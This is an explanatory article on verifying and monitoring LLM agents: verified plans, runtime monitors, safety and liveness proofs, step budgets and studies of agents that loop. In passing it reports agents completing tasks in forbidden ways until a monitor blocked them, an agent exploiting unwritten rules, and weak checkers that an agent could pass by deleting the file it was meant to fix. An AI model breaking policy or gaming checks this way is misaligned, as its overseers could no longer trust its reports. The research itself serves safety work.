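| | GPT-5.4-mini: completed without a violation | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with ready-made parts | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
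| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

A verified plan prevents violations only if the agent follows it, and these agents often did not. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, which also led the agents to complete properly tasks they had been completing in forbidden ways.

The ready-made parts are small plans for standard procedures, such as refunds. Dafny verifies each part once, and the model then reuses it. With these parts, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

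In the airline and shop tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an agent without a guard, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per reply, depending on the model, and the monitor's checks took almost no time. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper for all four models because the agents wasted fewer steps.

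These results come from a single attempt per task. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% without a violation. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without a plan, completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. But AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run of the 50 tasks, while Soteria allowed none.

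### What gets proved and what gets refused

The systems get their contracts from different places, and this largely determines what they can guarantee:

| | Source of the contracts | What is proved | What is only checked | Refused legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror (Shan and colleagues) | Derived from each call | Nothing | Whether the call can run | At most 4 warnings in 3,829 live calls |
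| File gate (Koomullil) | People, for each task | Certified steps meet their contracts | Each proposed action | 0 of 6 destructive actions |
| ToolGate (Liu and colleagues) | The tools' documentation | Properties of its own state, in outline | Each call and each result | An unknown share of the 29.4% rejected |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | A model's draft, corrected by people | The plan obeys contracts and policy | Each call and each result | Not measured directly |

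StateMirror has the best evidence on refusals because its warnings are easy to test. Shan and colleagues ran it on 385 tasks and let it issue warnings without blocking any calls. It gave 50 warnings, and in 46 cases the call then failed. If a gate refuses a refund, however, no error message shows whether the customer was entitled to the money, so a person has to judge the refusal.

Without such a review, the completion rate gives a rough idea of how much the guard hinders the agent. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. But 8 of the 13 tasks that Opus completed without a guard involved a violation. Some of the rules require the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent that wrote the correct file and stopped would have broken them. Whether those rules justify completing five fewer tasks depends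 on how much damage an unnoticed error in a file would do.

Writing contracts seems manageable. He et al. needed a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, which have only 24 to 41 formulas each. A company would probably spend most of its effort finding rules it had never written down, and the upgrade trick suggests that it would discover some of them only when an agent exploited their absence.

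In all these systems, ordinary checks provide the protection during a run, so a company could get much of the benefit without proving anything. A proof about the plan adds most when a rule requires a later step, such as reading a file back. A monitor can block a deletion that lacks a prior check, but at best it can detect at the end of the run that a later step is missing. Dafny can prove in advance that every path through the plan includes the step, though only for plans without loops, because Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier step.

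## What can be guaranteed about an agent that keeps running?

Soteria's plans end, so Dafny can check what must be true when they do. Many programs are meant to keep running. A web server answers requests until somebody switches it off, and an agent may watch a company's network or handle a shop's refunds in the same way. These runs have no final state, so they meet every postcondition under partial correctness and none under total correctness, even though a server that never stops is working as intended.

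Specifications for such programs therefore describe whole runs. A run is the sequence of states, possibly infinite, that a program passes through. A property is a set of allowed runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in that set.

### Safety and liveness

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, meaning that nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining liveness*, made the distinction precise:

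- If a run violates a safety property, the bad thing has happened by some particular moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.
- With a liveness property, it is never too late. However a run begins, it could still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

"The agent never refunds more than £500 a day" is a safety property, because once a payment breaks the limit, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. "The agent eventually pays every approved refund" is a liveness property, because however long a refund has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it. A monitor can therefore catch a safety violation when it happens, but it can never establish a liveness violation just by watching an unfinished run. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The agent pays every approved refund within 24 hours" is violated as soon as a refund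 is still unpaid when the 24 hours are up.

Total correctness combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety property is partial correctness, which means the program never stops in a state that violates the postcondition. The liveness property is termination. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs splits into a safety property and a liveness property. Their later paper, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), links safety to proofs that use an invariant and liveness to proofs that use a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as a loop variant.

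### An invariant for an endless loop

Put the refund agent's gate in an endless loop, and let `step` be one pass, in which the model makes a proposal and the gate pays or refuses. The `while` rule gives:

```
           {total ≤ 500} step {total ≤ 500}
--------------------------------------------------------
{total ≤ 500} while true do step {total ≤ 500 and false}
```

The conclusion's postcondition is a contradiction, so it shows only that the loop never finishes. But the premise is enough to prove the safety property. As in the earlier proof about the gate, the invariant holds before and after every pass, however long the agent runs.

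This leaves out the moments in the middle of a pass. Suppose a gate paid first, then checked the limit and asked the bank to return the money if the payment had exceeded it. The triple for `step` would still be true, but the shop would be over its limit for a while, and would stay over it if the bank never answered. To prove that the invariant holds at every moment, we have to show that each command within the pass preserves it.

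### Requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Dantas and colleagues describe it as the dominant specification language in work on verifying language-model agents. Two requirements for the refund agent could be:

```
safety:    always (total ≤ 500)
liveness:  always (approved(order) implies eventually refunded(order))
```

The "always" in the liveness requirement matters. Without it, the formula would cover only the orders that were already approved when the agent started.

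*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks requirements like these before an agent acts. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defense against instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. In CaMeL, a model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT translates this program into a finite-state machine, and a tool called a model checker examines every path through it. For an agent in a security team, one safety requirement is that it never isolates a computer from the network without approval, and one liveness requirement is that it eventually closes every ticket it has opened.

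If a plan leaves out the approval, the checker returns a path that reaches the isolation step without approval, and the model can use this path to repair the plan. To check that the ticket is eventually closed, the checker looks for a path that repeats a cycle forever while the ticket stays open. The checker can find this liveness violation in finite time because the machine has finitely many states.

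Loops make termination harder to prove. CaMeLoT does not count a loop's passes, so its model of the loop may either continue or exit after each one. The model covers everything the real loop could do, so this simplification won't cause the checker to miss a safety violation, though it may cause it to reject a safe plan. But the model also includes a path that never exits, even for a loop over ten messages, which always ends. That path violates the requirement that every run eventually finishes. To prove termination, the checker would have to assume that loops exit, which is reasonable in CaMeL because it doesn't allow arbitrary `while` loops.

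Other work on agents proves only safety. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), for example, presents an architecture that enforces invariants on every state change and leaves liveness to a later paper.

### A gate that refuses everything

The easiest way to keep the refund agent within its limit is to use a gate that refuses every proposal. The total stays at 0, so `total ≤ 500` always holds, but no customer gets a refund. This gate violates the liveness requirement once somebody approves an order.

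A better gate cannot guarantee liveness by itself, though, because the model might never propose a refund for order 17. The shop can only guarantee an outcome that ordinary code can bring about, such as handing the order to an employee if it is still unpaid after a day:

```
always (approved(order) implies
        eventually (refunded(order) or escalated(order)))
```

Nikolaou and colleagues' security team has a similar policy, under which the agent must resolve a ticket or escalate it before finishing.

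No variant built from the order records and the total can prove that the agent finishes its work on each request. The model could propose £1,000 over and over, and a refusal changes neither the records nor the total. The number of refunds is still limited. The money left, `500 - total`, is never negative, and every accepted refund lowers it by at least 1, so the agent can make at most 500 refunds in a day.

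### Adding a step budget

The remedy is to count the passes. This loop handles one customer's request:

```
steps := 20; finished := false;
while not finished and steps > 0 do (
    steps := steps - 1;
    order, amount, finished := any values;
    if amount > 0 and total + amount ≤ 500
    then refund(order, amount)
    else skip
)
```

The model chooses `finished` as well as the refund, but it cannot change `steps`. A run might begin like this:

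| Pass | Proposal | Gate | Money left | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 500 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | pays | 300 | 19 |
| 2 | 1,000 | refuses | 300 | 18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | refuses | 300 | 17 |

The variant is `steps`. The loop's test ensures that it is positive before each pass, and each pass lowers it by 1, so the loop makes at most 20 passes whatever the model does. With the invariant `total ≤ 500 and steps ≥ 0`, the postcondition is:

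```
total ≤ 500 and (finished or steps = 0)
```

The agent can still run forever by executing this loop once for each request. If it takes requests in order of arrival, it eventually reaches every request, because the number of requests ahead of any given one falls each time the agent completes the loop.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives the same kind of proof for an agent that repeatedly revises a draft. The agent normally stops based on signals computed from its drafts, but the proof relies only on the cap on the number of rounds, which those signals cannot override. The paper does not guarantee that the drafts converge.

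The counter also has to survive a crash. If the program kept `steps` only in memory, every restart would set it back to 20. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) guard against this in *Bounded Loops* by reading one of their counters from a permanent log. When they removed this safeguard as an experiment, the test run never ended.

Their system also lets a failed task send work back to an earlier task. This repair restores the attempts of the earlier task and every task that depends on it. The number of attempts left can therefore rise, so it isn't a variant. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use the pair (repairs left, attempts left), ordered lexicographically. With three tasks, five attempts each and two repairs, a repair might change the pair from (2, 3) to (1, 13), which is smaller because its first number is smaller. The operator can calculate in advance that the run makes at most (2 + 1)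 × 15 = 45 attempts.

Two tasks with separate repair budgets can send each other back forever only if something refills the budgets. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that all tasks must share one budget to prevent this, but separate budgets that are never refilled would also run out.

### Who decides that the work is done?

In the refund loop, `finished` means only that the model has declared itself finished. This is common. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide when to stop. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, for example, the agent continues until the model produces output without a tool call, with a cap on turns as a backstop.

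Bhardwaj and colleagues instead have a separate program check the work after each attempt. The agent can't modify this checker, and a task counts as done only if the checker accepts the result. The postcondition then becomes "the checker accepted the work, or the budget ran out", which is more useful if the checker is good. But in their own collection of agent loops, the researchers found 47 checkers that could accept missing or inadequate work. With the worst kind, an agent could delete the file it was supposed to fix and pass on its first attempt.

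Even a correct budget with a correct checker guarantees only that the run stops. While Bhardwaj and colleagues were preparing their paper, the agent in one of their loops kept returning empty output, so every run used up its whole budget and accomplished nothing, even though the termination theorem held.

### Calls that never return

The rule for variants requires every pass to finish. If the model's provider accepts a request and never replies, `steps` stays at 19 forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues explicitly assume in their theorem that each call to the agent and to the checker ends. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for workflows in which several agents exchange messages, and guarantees that the agents never deadlock, with each waiting for another. This guarantee also doesn't cover model calls that never return, which the paper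 leaves to future work on timeouts.

A timeout limits how long the program waits for a reply. If each of the 20 passes makes one model call and one tool call, and each call has a timeout of 60 seconds, the calls take at most 40 minutes in total. The guarantee can then be that the program finishes by a deadline, which is a safety property, rather than only that it finishes eventually. This guarantee relies on the computer's clock and operating system, so they become part of the trusted base.

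A timeout ends the wait but doesn't necessarily stop the action, so a refund that times out needs the same precautions as one whose confirmation is lost.

### How often do agents loop or run out of steps?

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that repeatedly call a model or a tool without an effective limit. Their tool traces each loop through the code, including loops that an agent framework creates implicitly, and checks whether a limit covers it. The tool flagged 340 loops. A language model narrowed these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by reading the code. In 26 of the 68, model output controlled when the loop ended.

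One came from a virtual assistant published by Nvidia. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on retries. Another project asked a model to write a plan and repeated the request until the program could read the result.

The 68 loops belong to 47 projects, or 0.7% of those searched. This is a minimum, because the tool may have missed some loops. The researchers confirmed that the loops could run forever, but not that any had done so. Some of the projects had set a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on an inner agent's turns does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent, so the outer loop needs its own variant.

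An agent's loop may be bounded even if the project's own settings contain no limit. *λ_A* (2026) reports that 86 of 663 agent configurations on GitHub set a maximum number of iterations, but it also found five other ways of stopping, including rules built into the framework.

When limits do exist, agents often reach them. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with at most 50 steps per task. Five leading models from early 2026 failed 422 times when they had both a picture and a text description of the screen. In 51% of these failures the agent used all 50 steps, in 26% it gave up, and in 23% it stopped too early with most of the work done. The smaller model Qwen3.5 failed 119 times, and in about half of those runs it got stuck repeating an action, in one case making 38 identical swipes in a row.

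*BrowserForge* (2026) reports even more repetition by a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Of 100 runs on web tasks, 71 ended in unproductive repetition. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times although the page did not change. Only 8 runs counted as reaching the 30-step limit without such a pattern, and 11 ended cleanly.

Newer models still get stuck on hard tasks. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 90 physical puzzles for simulated robots, such as separating interlocked parts. Most agents had about three hours per puzzle. Of 2,214 failed runs, 40.4% used up the budget, and in another 28.5% the agent gave up, judging that time was short. One Opus run stopped this way with about 28 minutes left. In a sample of 486 failed runs, a run counted as stuck if a single step took at least a third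 of the run and three or more failed attempts. By this measure, 53% of the runs were stuck when the agent had only cameras and other sensors, and 38% were stuck when it had full access to the simulator.

These figures don't measure how often agents get stuck in everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult tasks, and short limits make running out more likely. They do show that a budget can stop an agent that is making progress and let a stuck one continue. On the iPhone tasks that required knowledge of the user's habits, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50, so a limit of 30 would have cut off most of its successes. A higher limit would have let Qwen3.5 swipe for longer.

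A second limit can stop the agent after several attempts in a row without progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a scripted worker, a budget of ten attempts and a limit of three attempts in a row without progress. When the worker made no progress from the start, the loop stopped after three attempts instead of ten. However, the program needs a reliable measure of progress, or it will also stop an agent that is about to succeed.

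### Where the agent stops

Since agents often run out of budget, the specification should cover the state in which they stop. An agent moving a customer to a different flight might use its last step to cancel the old booking. The customer then has no flight, but the run still satisfies "finished or `steps = 0`".

An invariant can prevent this because it holds after every pass, including the last:

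```
canceled(old) implies booked(new)
```

The gate enforces this by refusing the cancellation until the new booking exists. An agent that runs out of steps may leave the customer with two bookings, which is usually easier to put right than having none. Bhardwaj and colleagues also reserve part of the time limit for a written handover. If the limit is 30 minutes, for example, the agent must stop work after 28 and use the last two to describe what it has done and what remains.
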